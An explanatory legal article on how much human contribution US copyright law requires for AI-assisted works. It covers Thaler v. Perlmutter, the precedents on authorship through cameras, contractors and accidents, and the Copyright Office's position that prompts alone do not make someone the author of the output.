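# How much human work makes an AI-assisted work copyrightable: the question left open by Thaler v. Perlmutter

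## What did the Thaler case settle, and what did it leave open?

Copyright gives the author of a work, such as a novel, photograph, song or computer program, the exclusive right to copy it and to make new works from it. In the United States, the author must be a human being. This rule, called the human authorship requirement, mattered little in practice until the arrival of generative AI, which produces pictures, text, music or code from an instruction called a prompt. The person who writes the prompt does not draw the lines or choose the words of the output, so it is unclear whether that person is its author.

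People rarely stop at one prompt, though. They might revise the prompt many times, choose one image from the results, repaint a hand, and place the image in a comic book beside captions they wrote. The result is an AI-assisted work, meaning one to which a person and an AI system both contributed. US law has no settled measure of how much the person must contribute to count as its author.

Lawyers and journalists cite *Thaler v. Perlmutter* more often than any other case on whether AI-assisted works can be copyrighted. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with a machine as its only author. He lost at the US Copyright Office, in a federal trial court and in a federal appeals court, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his case. The outcome is much narrower than a ruling on AI art in general, though many accounts treat it as one.

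### The copyright law needed to follow the case

The Copyright Act of 1976 protects "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A work is original if its author created it without copying and with a little creativity. The Supreme Court called the required level of creativity "extremely low" in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone* (1991). A work is fixed when it is recorded in a stable form, such as a saved image file. AI output usually meets both requirements.

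Authorship is the difficult requirement because the Copyright Act never defines "author". The closest thing to a working definition comes from *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a 1989 case about a commissioned sculpture, in which the Supreme Court described the author, as a general rule, as "the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression".

That phrase depends on the distinction between ideas and expression. Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, shapes, colours or sounds of a work, but not the idea behind them. A painter can own the copyright in a particular picture of a lighthouse in a storm, with its colours and its angle against the sea, but not the idea of painting one. A prompt often reads like an idea, while the expression appears in the output, so much of the argument about prompting is over whether the person turned the idea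 into that expression.

Copyright begins when the author creates the work. *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), the government's filing in the Supreme Court, explains that registration with the Copyright Office is a separate step, optional but valuable. The owner of a US work generally cannot sue a copier until the Office has either registered the work or refused to. Registering before the copying starts can make more money remedies available, and the certificate is initial evidence that the copyright is valid. A refusal is the Office's opinion that no copyright exists, but it does not destroy a copyright, and the applicant can ask the Office to reconsider twice and then sue. The applicants in these suits sued Shira Perlmutter as Register of Copyrights, the head of the Office.

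A derivative work builds on an earlier one, as a film builds on a novel. A compilation, such as a poetry anthology, brings existing material together, and its editor can earn protection for the selection and arrangement without having written any of the pieces. In both cases, the Copyright Act limits the new copyright to what the new author added, so the anthology's editor gets no rights in the poems. In much AI-assisted work, a person can likewise own what they added without having any claim to the material it builds on.

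### The picture and its missing author

Thaler built a system he called the Creativity Machine, which generated a picture he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". (Some news reports call the system DABUS, which is the one in Thaler's parallel campaign over patents, but the court papers use the name Creativity Machine.) On the registration form, which the appeals court dates to 19 May 2019, he listed the machine as the author and himself as the owner. In the space for what the author had created, he wrote "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine".

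The Office refused because no human being had created the work. Thaler asked it to reconsider. He agreed that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship" but argued that the rule requiring it was unconstitutional and had no support in the statute. He also argued that the picture was a work made for hire, the category under which an employer counts as the author of what an employee makes. The Office's Review Board issued the final refusal in February 2022, noting in response to the work-for-hire argument that Thaler had no contract with his machine.

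In court, Thaler changed his account, adding that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI", which sounds a lot like a claim to be the author himself. Judge Beryl Howell, ruling in 2023, would not consider this claim because courts review an agency's decision on the record the agency had, and Thaler had told the Copyright Office something different for years. She upheld the Office's refusal and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright".

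### The appeals court's argument from the text

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit decided the appeal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 130 F.4th 1039, on 18 March 2025. Judge Patricia Millett, writing for a three-judge panel, held that the Copyright Act requires a human being to have authored the work "in the first instance".

She reached this conclusion by asking what the Act's provisions would mean if a machine could be an author. Copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so the author must be able to own property. It ordinarily lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a machine has no lifespan. When an author dies, the right to end certain earlier transfers passes to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren. Unpublished works are protected whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and a machine has neither. Transfers require a signature,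 and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. The Act treats the machines it mentions as things that people own, use and repair.

No single item on that list is decisive, as Millett conceded. For example, married women in the nineteenth century wrote books that qualified for copyright even though the law barred them from owning it. The argument depends on the items taken together, and history supports it. The Register of Copyrights was already asking in 1966 whether computer-made works were basically of human authorship, and the Office wrote a human-origin rule into its manual in 1973. Congress used the word "author" again in 1976 with this history in place.

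Thaler's best reply was that companies and governments can be authors under the Act, though they are not human. Millett answered that the Act says only that an employer "is considered the author", which transfers a human's authorship rather than creating authorship from nothing. Arguing for Thaler in *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Ryan Abbott (2026) pointed to a passage that is harder for her to explain. The Act's definition of a "United States work" refers to authors that are "legal entities" with headquarters in the country, and it does not use the word "considered". This is a decent textual point, but it extends only to companies, which, unlike the Creativity Machine, can hold property and sign contracts.

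The panel based its decision on the Copyright Act alone and did not address the Office's argument that the Constitution also requires a human author. Congress could therefore change the rule unless the Constitution forbids it, which no one has tested.

### Two questions the court set aside

The first was Thaler's claim that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. The panel said it "cannot reach that argument" because Howell had found that Thaler gave it up before the Office, and his opening brief on appeal disputed her finding in only one sentence. Under the rule of waiver, a party who fails to raise a point in time loses the right to have it decided. The case therefore left open whether building and running a generator can make someone the author of its output.

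The second question was how much a human must contribute. The U.S. Court of Appeals acknowledged that the Copyright Office had refused to protect AI-generated images even when the applicant named a human author, as with the pictures in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, and that some people thought the Office was wrong. The court said these "line-drawing disagreements" were "neither here nor there" because Thaler had named a machine as sole author.

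In the same passage, the court wrote that the human authorship requirement does not prohibit copyright in work made with AI's help. It requires only that the author be human, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", a sentence that people hoping for broad protection like to quote. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary published soon after the ruling, concluded that the practical effect of the requirement "will be thin" because it comes down to replacing the machine's name with a person's. Dennis Crouch (2026), in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, noted that government lawyers had quoted that sentence from the ruling to the Supreme Court. He thought it could cover more AI users than the Copyright Office had so far accepted.

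This probably puts too much weight on one sentence. Read literally, the sentence would make Thaler the author of his picture, since he created, operated and used the machine, but a few pages later the court expressly declined to decide whether he was. The government's brief also repeats the Copyright Office's view that prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author. The safer reading is that using AI does not disqualify a work from copyright, but that the court did not say what the human has to do.

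### What the Supreme Court was asked, and what its refusal means

Thaler's request to the Supreme Court also didn't address how much human work is enough. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Abbott asked whether AI output made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" can be copyrighted. That question assumes there was no such contribution, whereas the wider dispute is about what counts as one. If the justices had taken the case and answered no, an illustrator who spends a week prompting and repainting would still not know whether that work counts as a direct, traditional contribution.

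Sauer and colleagues made this point when they urged the Court not to take the case. They wrote that it did not raise questions about "the nature or extent of the human contribution" needed to register an AI-assisted work, because Thaler had disavowed any human contribution. Abbott objected that Thaler had disclaimed only *traditional* authorship, and that the phrase about no creative contribution from a human came from the Office. He is right that the Office wrote that phrase, but "created autonomously by machine" were Thaler's own words. Abbott's reply brief then weakened his case by listing other refused works, including *Zarya of the Dawn*, in which human involvement went "far beyond the involvement in the present case". Those refusals give the Court good reason to take up the larger question some day, but little reason to do so in a case about Thaler's picture.

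The Court denied the petition without comment on 2 March 2026, as Scott Bomboy reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). The Supreme Court chooses nearly all its cases. The losing side asks for a writ of certiorari, an order to send the case up from the lower court, and the Court grants it only if at least four of the nine justices want to hear the case. The justices turn most petitions away, often for reasons unrelated to who was right. For instance, the appeals courts may all agree, or the facts may make the case a poor one for deciding the legal question. The rule is still the one Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes stated in 1923, that a denial "imports no expression of opinion upon the merits".

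The denial made Thaler's defeat final but did not change the law. The D.C. Circuit's opinion binds the federal trial court in Washington and later panels of the same appeals court. Other courts can follow it but don't have to. They will very likely follow it on the narrow point, since the Seventh Circuit held in 2011 that authors must be human and the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2018 that an animal cannot be an author.

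Headlines have often been wrong about this. One example is Gerald Webber's article for marketers, *The Supreme Court Just Confirmed AI Images Can't Be Owned* (2026), which a Montana newspaper's website carried that June. Its title contains two mistakes. The Court left a ruling in place but did not confirm it, and that ruling concerned an image with no human author named, which is only a small part of what "AI images" covers. The summary published with the article uses the more careful phrase "purely AI-generated images".

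Other commentators saw the gap straight away. In *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little*, The Decoder asks whether a well-crafted prompt is enough for copyright or whether a person must also rework the output or train a specialised model. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) says the justices left the appeals ruling standing and "unaddressed". Jacob Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, said the denial ended Thaler's case, "at least for now". AI Law Wiki's *Supreme Court Denies Review Thaler v Perlmutter* (2026) lists a March note by the law firm Jones Walker whose title describes the courts as moving on to "the Harder Question of AI-Assisted Authorship". Munck Wilson, another law firm, calls the open question "The Thaler Gap" in *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*.

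### How wide the gap is

It helps to set the possible cases in a row, from a machine working alone to a person using ordinary software.

| What the person did | Where US appeals courts stand |
|---|---|
| Named the machine as sole author and claimed no part in the work | No copyright (D.C. Circuit, 2025) |
| Built, owned or ran the system, and claims authorship on that ground | No ruling; the D.C. Circuit treated the argument as waived |
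| Wrote one prompt and kept the output | No ruling |
| Wrote many prompts, compared outputs and revised | No ruling |
| Fed in a drawing of their own, or edited or arranged the output | No ruling on AI output; older law protects what the person added |
| Used a camera or ordinary software as a tool | Copyright, if the result is original |

Courts have ruled on cases at both ends of the table. The rulings behind the bottom row go back to 1884, when the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph, and the U.S. Court of Appeals contrasted Thaler's case with a 2018 trial court decision on films made with motion-capture software. Even the bottom row is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, complained to the Office in 2023 that a broad definition of "generative AI" could cover tools its members have used for years.

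Nearly everyone who uses a generator falls into one of the four middle rows. On the second row, Sauer and colleagues argued as litigants that owning the machine might make Thaler the owner of any physical copies it produces, but that copyright still depends on whether he is the author. No court adopted that position. The fourth row is the subject of *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a suit in a Colorado federal court over an image that took its maker hundreds of prompts, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* covers a second suit that raises the same problem. Colorado lies outside the D.C. Circuit, so the judge there could disagree with Millett even if she had decided the point. *Allen* was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no appeals court ruling on any of the four middle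 rows had surfaced by early December.

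## Who is the author when a machine or another person carries out the work?

*Thaler* didn't decide how much human work is enough, so lawyers argue from older cases in which someone had an idea but a camera, a hired hand, the weather or a computer program did some of the making. The judges in those cases considered how far the claimant controlled the details, whether the claimant could foresee the result, who carried out the work, and whether the claimant accepted the result as their own. Someone who prompts an image generator has nearly always accepted the result and has hardly ever carried out the work, so most of the argument is about control and foresight.

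### The photographer and the camera

Napoleon Sarony photographed Oscar Wilde in New York in January 1882. A lithography firm, Burrow-Giles, sold 85,000 copies of one portrait without permission. When Sarony sued, the firm argued that a photograph has no author because a camera mechanically reproduces whatever is in front of it. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* in 1884. Justice Samuel Miller, writing for the Court, defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and relied on the trial court's finding that Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume, draperies and accessories, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

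Sarony made each of those decisions before the exposure, and anyone can see them in the print. He was the author because he controlled the scene, even though the camera produced the image.

Miller left open whether an ordinary photograph, taken without such preparations, would qualify. Later judges were more generous, and a tourist's snapshot now normally gets copyright because the tourist chose where to stand and when to press the button. People who want copyright for prompters reasonably ask why writing a page of careful description should count for less than those choices.

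The copyright in a snapshot can be very narrow. The U.S. Copyright Office's brief in *Allen*, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), discusses a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church, which Sony imitated for a television film. The First Circuit held in 2013 that the photographer's copyright covered only what he had added to the scene. It did not cover the pose, the clothes, the things the pair carried, or the church against a bright blue sky, because he had found these in the world.

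A court could treat AI output the same way and ask which visible features came from the user. At least some features of a photograph almost always come from the photographer, because where they stood affects the picture. If the user wrote only a one-line prompt, there may be no such features, since the user may have supplied only an idea.

The report of Sarony's case in the lower court, *Sarony v. Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co*, includes a thought experiment that applies rather well to AI generators. It describes a painter who could put a picture on the canvas with one stroke, "just as he conceived it". The picture would still be a product of the painter's mind, so it cannot matter how quickly or easily it was made. This answers the objection that prompting is too easy to count. But the example also depends on the painter foreseeing the picture, and a person who is surprised by the result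 of a prompt did not foresee it.

### Effort counts for nothing by itself

Copyright does not depend on how easy or hard a work was to make. In *Feist*, the 1991 case that set the low bar for creativity, a Kansas telephone company called Rural had sued a directory publisher for copying about 1,300 of its white-pages listings. Rural had worked to compile them, but the Supreme Court held that labour alone does not earn copyright, rejecting the theory known as "sweat of the brow". It also held that listing subscribers alphabetically took no creativity. Writing six hundred prompts therefore helps a claimant only if the prompts shaped the picture.

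In *Meshwerks, Inc. v. Toyota Motor Sales U.S.A., Inc.* (2008), Neil Gorsuch, then a Tenth Circuit judge and now a Supreme Court justice, applied that rule to people making images on computers. The Tenth Circuit's rulings bind the Colorado court hearing *Allen*.

Toyota wanted digital models of its vehicles for advertising, and a subcontractor, Meshwerks, made the base layer. Its staff covered each vehicle with a grid of tape, measured the intersections with a jointed arm connected to a computer, and used software to join the points into a wire frame. The result was rough, so they reshaped it by hand and added wheels, headlights and door handles from photographs. By Meshwerks's account, about 90 percent of the data points in the finished models came from this handwork. Each vehicle took 80 to 100 hours in total.

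The Tenth Circuit held that the models had no copyright. They were accurate pictures of vehicles that Toyota's designers had created, and Meshwerks had chosen no lighting, shading, angle or background, all of which other firms added later. The next day, William Patry (2008), whose copyright treatise Gorsuch cites repeatedly, called the opinion persuasive but still had doubts about the result.

One sentence from *Meshwerks* is likely to come up in every AI case: "we look only at the final product, not the process". Gorsuch was explaining why skill and labour could not rescue an unoriginal result. Taken literally, the sentence would help prompters, because a typical generated image has the lighting, angle and background that the wire frames lacked. But a court can see from a picture that it is creative without being able to see who created it. To find out where the look of the models had come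 from, Gorsuch did examine the process, including the purchase order for Meshwerks to "digitize and model" the vehicles and the division of work among the firms.

Who created a work is a matter of evidence. In a dispute over a product called the Maniken, the Tenth Circuit (2020) treated copyrightability as a mixed question of law and fact, so disputed facts can go to a jury.

### Telling someone else what to make

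The "translates an idea" definition of an author comes from *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*. A group that campaigned for homeless people in Washington had asked the sculptor James Earl Reid to make a modern Nativity scene with a homeless family on a steam grate. Its members visited his studio and insisted on a shopping cart where Reid had proposed suitcases or shopping bags. They also built the base. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that Reid was not the group's employee, so the group could not claim the copyright as his employer. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether the group was a joint author, meaning one of two or more authors who share a copyright because they intended to merge their contributions into a single work. Lawyers now quote the definition against people who prompt AI systems, but the client in *Reid* might still have been an author. Its claim was stronger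 than that of someone who only gave instructions, because it also built the base.

Three months later, in *S.O.S., Inc. v. Payday, Inc.* (1989), the Ninth Circuit considered whether a client who only gave instructions was an author. Payday, a payroll company, had ordered software from S.O.S. and then copied it. When S.O.S. sued, Payday argued that its controller, Sharon Goodman, was a joint author. Goodman had told the programmers what tasks the software should perform and how it should sort data, but she wrote no code and did not understand any computer language. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the court, held that this was not authorship, reasoning that a person who supplies an idea is no more the author of a program than the person who supplies the disk.

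Fletcher relied on an earlier Pennsylvania case, *Whelan v. Jaslow*, that is less favorable to prompters than her own case. The owner of a dental laboratory had dictated what his software should do and had helped design the wording and layout of some of its screens. The trial judge still treated the programmer as the sole author. He compared the owner to someone who describes a building to an architect and does not become a co-author "no matter how detailed the ideas and limitations". If that were the rule for pictures, adding detail to a prompt would never help the prompter's claim to authorship. The judge's main concern, however, was who had written the code, which is very different from a description of what the program does. A description of how a picture looks is much closer to what copyright protects in a picture.

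Even supplying a sketch may not make someone an author. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes*, decided by the Eleventh Circuit in 1990, a builder had given an outside designer a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted for a house and had approved the finished drawings. The court held that he had conveyed ideas and was not an author of the drawings.

James Andrien, a real estate agent on Long Beach Island, New Jersey, fared better. He wanted a more complete and legible map of the island than the one the local chamber of commerce handed out. According to Judge Joseph Weis's opinion in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), Andrien collected local tax maps and a divers' map of shipwrecks, surveyed the island for landmarks and missing street names, and worked out the scale by driving between intersections and reading his odometer. Carolyn Haines, a print shop employee,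 photographed the maps to bring them to one scale, typed the street labels and pasted up the composite. Andrien came in almost daily for about an hour over three weeks, and he testified that she worked "with me at her elbow practically".

The trial judge decided that Haines, or her employer, had made the map, because Andrien had done none of the layout. The Third Circuit reversed, holding that an author can authorise someone else to put the expression into physical form, so long as that person's part is "rote or mechanical transcription" that does not change the work intellectually or add a highly technical enhancement. The case had not gone to trial, so the court took Andrien's account as true. Weis warned that Haines might be a joint author if she had done more than Andrien said.

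Most generated images fail that condition. If a prompt asks for an old woman in a spaceship, the system has to supply her face, her chair and the view from the window, which is more than transcription. But the condition may be less strict than it sounds. Haines surely made some choices about lettering and layout, and the court discounted them. WilmerHale's *What Constitutes Authorship of a Computer Program for Purposes of Copyright?* describes a Second Circuit decision that relied on *Andrien* and apparently accepted a jury's finding that a programmer's coding was rote. If coding can be rote, a person who specifies a program closely enough could be its author without writing any of the code, and Goodman may have lost because she specified too little.

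The same reasoning applies to people who direct from a distance. Open Casebook's *Week 5*, a set of course readings, reprints a 1999 ruling by Harold Baer, a trial judge in New York, on underwater footage of the *Titanic*. Alexander Lindsay claimed to be the footage's author although he never dived to the wreck or touched the cameras. By his account, he drew storyboards with specific camera angles, helped design and build the lighting towers, and gave the crew detailed instructions every day. He then directed the filming from the ship above and screened the footage each evening to check that he had the images he wanted.

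Baer refused to dismiss the claim. He wrote that a person may be an author if their control is such "that the final product duplicates his conceptions and visions" of the film. He too was taking the claimant's account as true, and he said it was too early to tell whether Lindsay would win. He contrasted Lindsay with the producer in *Geshwind v. Garrick*, who had hired a computer graphics company to make a 15-second animation. That producer was not the author because few, if any, of his suggestions ended up in the animation.

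Lindsay screened footage in the evenings much as a prompter checks a new batch of images, but he was comparing it with camera angles he had already drawn. Prompters sometimes work that way too, but they often find out what they want by seeing it.

Film directors are a familiar example of people who create through other people's work. In a study of film authorship, Dougherty (2001) concluded that a person who actually controls the creation of minimally creative expression is an author under US law. The legal scholar Christine Haight Farley has argued that Sarony, too, relied on assistants, who staged the scene and operated the camera. The U.S. Copyright Office calls this irrelevant because the Supreme Court did not consider it in 1884, which is fair as a matter of precedent. But if Farley is right, the photograph in that case was made partly by directing other people.

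### Accidents, gardens and adoption

Lindsay's claim depended on getting what he had planned, but in *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), the Second Circuit suggested that an author may not need a plan. Engravers had made mezzotints, prints from a roughened metal plate, of old paintings that anyone was free to copy. The court held that the mezzotints differed enough from the paintings to have their own copyright, and added that they could have it even if the differences were accidental. A copyist with bad eyesight, or one startled by a clap of thunder, might produce a variation by accident and then "adopt it as his and copyright it". The adoption argument, that a person becomes the author of an unplanned result by accepting it, comes from this case.

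The passage is probably dictum, a remark the court did not need for its decision and later courts are free to ignore. There was evidence that the engravers had not been trying to imitate the paintings, so nothing in the case depended on accidents. The U.S. Copyright Office points out that a New York trial court called the passage dictum in 1995. But the idea has some support in the Tenth Circuit, where Gorsuch wrote in *Meshwerks* that "the accidental or spontaneous artist" does not lose copyright for failing to intend art. Although this was also dictum, a trial judge in Colorado, which is in the Tenth Circuit, will pay more attention to it than to a remark from a New York court.

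The scope of the thunderclap passage matters more than whether it is binding. It covers an engraver whose own hand slipped on their own plate at the sound of thunder. A potter who likes the way a glaze ran in the kiln is in roughly the same position. Someone who picks up a beautiful shell on a beach has also accepted a result they did not plan, but they are obviously not its author, so acceptance alone cannot be enough. The person must also have made the thing, or at least taken part in the process that made it.

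*Kelley v. Chicago Park District* raised the question of how much a person must contribute to a work to be its author. The artist Chapman Kelley planted two huge ovals of wildflowers in a Chicago park in 1984. Twenty years later the park authority cut the garden back, and he sued under a law that protects visual artists' work from mutilation. The Seventh Circuit ruled against him in 2011, holding that a living garden has no author in the copyright sense, because "works owing their form to the forces of nature cannot be copyrighted", and that it also changes too much to count as fixed.

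Kelley chose the species, laid out the beds and tended them, which is much more than finding a shell. A prompter does something similar by setting the starting conditions, letting a process run and discarding results they dislike. *Kelley* therefore counts against prompters, but it does not settle the question. An image file does not change as a garden does, so the court's reasoning about fixation does not apply to it. The court also did not have to decide whether a machine built by people counts as a force of nature.

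### When the program does most of the work

In *Design Data v. Unigate* (2017), a software company argued that its copyright in a program extended to files other people had made with it. Design Data sold a program for making drawings and models of structural steel, and it accused Unigate of importing files that contractors in China had made with pirated copies. The Ninth Circuit noted a test from earlier authority, under which a program's owner might own the output if the program "does the lion's share of the work" and the user's role is "marginal". Design Data lost on this point because it had not shown that its program did that much of the work.

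The phrase "lion's share" came from *Torah Soft v. Drosnin* (2001), about a program that searched the Hebrew Bible for hidden messages. The user typed a word or phrase and the program found the pattern, and the New York trial judge considered the user's part marginal. Typing a word or phrase is uncomfortably close to writing a short prompt. But in the 2018 decision on films made with motion-capture software, a California court applied the same test and held that the actors and directors had contributed too much for the software's owner to claim the result.

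These courts measured a person's share of the execution. That works when the choice is between a programmer and a user. It works less well for a generator, because the developer never imagined the particular picture and may have no better claim to it than the user. The user's share can be small even when no one else has a larger share that copyright recognises.

### An artist who cannot own the result

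The U.S. Copyright Office compares a prompter with an art collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and reviews several attempts before accepting one. The collector is not the author of the painting, and *S.O.S.* and *M.G.B. Homes* support the comparison. But in those cases someone else could be the author. S.O.S. held the copyright instead of Payday, and a client who wants the copyright can negotiate a written agreement to get it.

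A client who commissions work without getting a written transfer of the copyright can usually still use the work. CALI's *Chapter 5*, from an online copyright casebook, includes the case of the film-maker Larry Cohen, who used special-effects footage in *The Stuff* without such a transfer. The effects company still owned the copyright in the footage, but the Ninth Circuit held that Cohen had an implied licence to use it. Someone who prompts an AI generator needs no licence from the generator and cannot buy a copyright from it. If that person is not the author of the output, there may be no copyright for anyone to own, in which case competitors can copy it freely.

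The analogy is weaker when a machine does the work, because there is no other possible author. Judges dividing credit between two people can be strict with the one who did less, since the work will have an owner either way. No court in these cases had to decide whether a client's detailed description would have been enough if no one else could have been the author. Still, the lack of another author does not turn an idea into expression. Fletcher rejected Goodman's claim because she had supplied only ideas, and that would have been equally true if the programmers had been machines.

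US courts have also left human work without a copyright owner. Peter Jaszi, a copyright scholar, cites an 1882 case in which an American firm claimed copyright in a colour lithograph by a German artist. The artist could not hold US copyright because he was not a citizen, but the court still did not treat the firm as the author.

Copyright does not always treat a machine like the person who would otherwise have done the job. Sarony dressed and posed Wilde, arranged the light, and recorded the scene with a camera, and he was the author of the photograph. If he had asked a painter to record the same scene, the painter would have been an author of the painting, and very likely the only one. So a prompter's claim cannot fail merely because a human illustrator, given the same prompt, would have owned the drawing.

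The best reply is that a painter, unlike a camera, decides how to render a sleeve. Once the photographer has chosen the scene, the position and the exposure, very little about the picture remains open. The more a user's choices determine what the picture looks like, the more a generator resembles the camera rather than the painter. The old cases cannot settle which it resembles more, because that depends on how a particular system responds to a particular prompt.

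## What does the US Copyright Office require of people who use AI?

Under the Copyright Office's working rule, people who use AI can register what they contributed themselves, as long as they exclude what the AI made. In the Office's view, writing prompts does not, for now, make someone the author of the output. The Office cannot wait for judges to decide whether a generator is more like a camera or a painter, because the Copyright Act requires it to register or refuse each of the about half a million applications it examines a year.

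### From a question in 1965 to the 2023 guidance

The fullest account of the rule is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), which starts with the Office's annual report for 1965. In that annual report, the Register of Copyrights, Abraham Kaminstein, wrote that computers had begun to raise "difficult questions of authorship". He thought the crucial question was whether a work was "basically one of human authorship", with the computer as an assisting instrument, or whether a machine had "conceived and executed" the expression in it. Barbara Ringer, who ran the division that examined applications, concluded that the Office could not refuse to register a work merely because someone had used a computer to make it.

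Kaminstein's question is easy to answer for a novel typed on a word processor, and for Thaler's picture as Thaler first described it, but harder when a person conceives something and a machine executes it. In its January 2026 brief in *Allen*, the U.S. Copyright Office wrote that an author "must conceive and execute the expressive elements of a work". That is stricter than what Kaminstein wrote, because he described the clear case of machine authorship, in which the machine does both, and did not say what follows when it does only one. The Office can fairly reply that he meant conceiving the expression, and that someone who asks for a lighthouse in a storm has not conceived the particular lighthouse that appears. This reply is more convincing for a short prompt than for a page of description.

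The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register Thaler's picture and then, in February 2023, narrowed the registration of *Zarya of the Dawn*. On 16 March 2023, it issued general rules in its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), a statement of policy on works that contain AI-generated material.

According to the National Law Review's summary of the guidance, the Office considers whether the AI's contribution is "mechanical reproduction" or the author's "own original mental conception", to which the author gave visible form. Both phrases come from the Supreme Court's opinion on the Oscar Wilde photograph. The answer depends on how the tool works and how the person used it. In the guidance's example, a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The system will probably produce one, but it will also determine the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line.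 The Office therefore compares someone who writes prompts to someone who commissions an artist.

In August 2023 the Copyright Office asked the public for views and received more than 10,000 comments from 67 countries. About half dealt with copyright in AI output. The vast majority of those commenters thought that existing law was adequate and that material made wholly by AI should have no copyright, but they disagreed about works made partly with AI. The Office published its conclusions in the Part 2 report on 29 January 2025.

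The report is not law, and courts decide for themselves what "author" means in the Copyright Act. But a judge reviewing a refusal to register a work gives the Office more leeway on its findings of fact, including those about how a particular generator works.

### AI as an aid

The report distinguishes using AI to assist a person's creativity from using it to replace that creativity. Assistance does not affect copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office reassured commenters from the creative industries, who had worried about tools they had used for years, such as software that makes an actor look younger, identifies chord progressions, finds errors in code or removes a crowd from the background of a shot. The distinction depends on how a person uses the system, so the same program can assist an author in one project and replace one in another. The Office did not take up a proposal from one company,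 Scenario, to sort works by type of platform and presume copyright for output from systems that handle several media.

Writers can also use AI to brainstorm without losing any copyright in what they then write. For example, a songwriter can ask a chatbot for song ideas, and a novelist can ask for a preliminary outline. According to the report, these writers keep their copyright because they refer to the output but do not incorporate it. That reasoning clearly applies to a list of themes but less clearly to an outline, because a novelist who follows a detailed outline scene by scene has arguably put some of it into the book.

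### Why prompts alone are not enough

Under the US Copyright Office's control test, a human must have determined the expressive elements of the output. The Office's report concludes that prompts alone do not meet this test, "given current generally available technology".

The Copyright Office says prompts alone are not enough for copyright, mainly because they work as instructions, which convey ideas. It accepts that a very detailed prompt could contain the expressive elements the user wants, but says the prompt still does not control how the system turns them into an output. When the Office tried a long prompt for a cat reading the newspaper, the output left out some of the requested details and included others the prompt had not specified.

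The same prompt can also produce many different pictures, so its words cannot have determined any one of them. The report acknowledges that some systems let the user fix the "seed", a number that starts the generation process. A Midjourney user who repeats a prompt with the same seed gets nearly the same image. The Office answers that even these systems cannot always guarantee perfect consistency. This is a weak answer, since copyright has never required an artist to be able to repeat a work exactly. A better answer is that fixing the seed makes a result repeatable without letting the user decide what it looks like.

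Some systems also rewrite the prompt before acting on it. For example, ChatGPT expanded users' requests into longer prompts for the image model DALL·E 3, so even a carefully worded request reached the model in different words.

The Office supports this position with the cases on clients and contractors, particularly *Andrien*, the island map case. It adds that a client can watch a human artist at work, direct them and understand what they are contributing, whereas even the developers of an AI model generally cannot explain why it included one element and left out another. If that is right, someone who prompts an AI has less control than a client, and a client who only gives directions is not an author.

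Commenters disagreed most about long prompts. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person should count as the author if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their "original conception of the work". The Kernochan Center, a copyright research centre at Columbia Law School, replied in effect that this would protect too much. A single prompt can yield any number of pictures, so a copyright that covered them all would be close to a copyright in a method of making pictures, which the Copyright Act does not allow. This is a good objection to owning every possible output, but it does not apply to a claim limited to the one picture the user kept.

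A prompt can have its own copyright as a piece of writing if it is creative enough. That copyright would stop others from copying the text of the prompt but would give the writer no rights in the picture.

### Effort, adoption and photography

Several commenters argued that users gain control by repeatedly revising their prompts. The Office rejected this argument for two reasons. First, effort does not count toward copyright, which follows from *Feist*, the telephone directory case. Second, a revised prompt works just like a first prompt. The user is "re-rolling" the dice, in the report's phrase, which produces more images to choose from but no more control over any of them.

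The comparison between revising a prompt and re-rolling dice is the least convincing part of the Copyright Office's report. A user who finds the sky too flat, asks for storm clouds and gets them has changed the picture in a way they chose, which a person throwing dice cannot do. The comparison does fit the rest of the picture, which may change at the same time for no reason the user can see.

The Office is more careful on this point in its 2026 brief, which argues that nothing in the record showed Jason Allen's first 623 prompts influencing how Midjourney processed the 624th. In a footnote, the Office said only that the case does not concern newer models, released in early 2025, that offer some ability to edit an image step by step in plain English. A person using one of those models can keep most of a picture and change one thing at a time, which leaves less to chance.

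Commenters also debated the adoption argument, though few used that name. The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association said that someone who prompts until the output matches what they want is like a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until it matches their vision. The Authors Guild compared the same person to a gambler spinning a roulette wheel. The Office sided with the Guild. It quoted the copyright scholars Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, who argue that if accepting a finished work were enough, copyright "would effectively vest adopters with rights in ideas".

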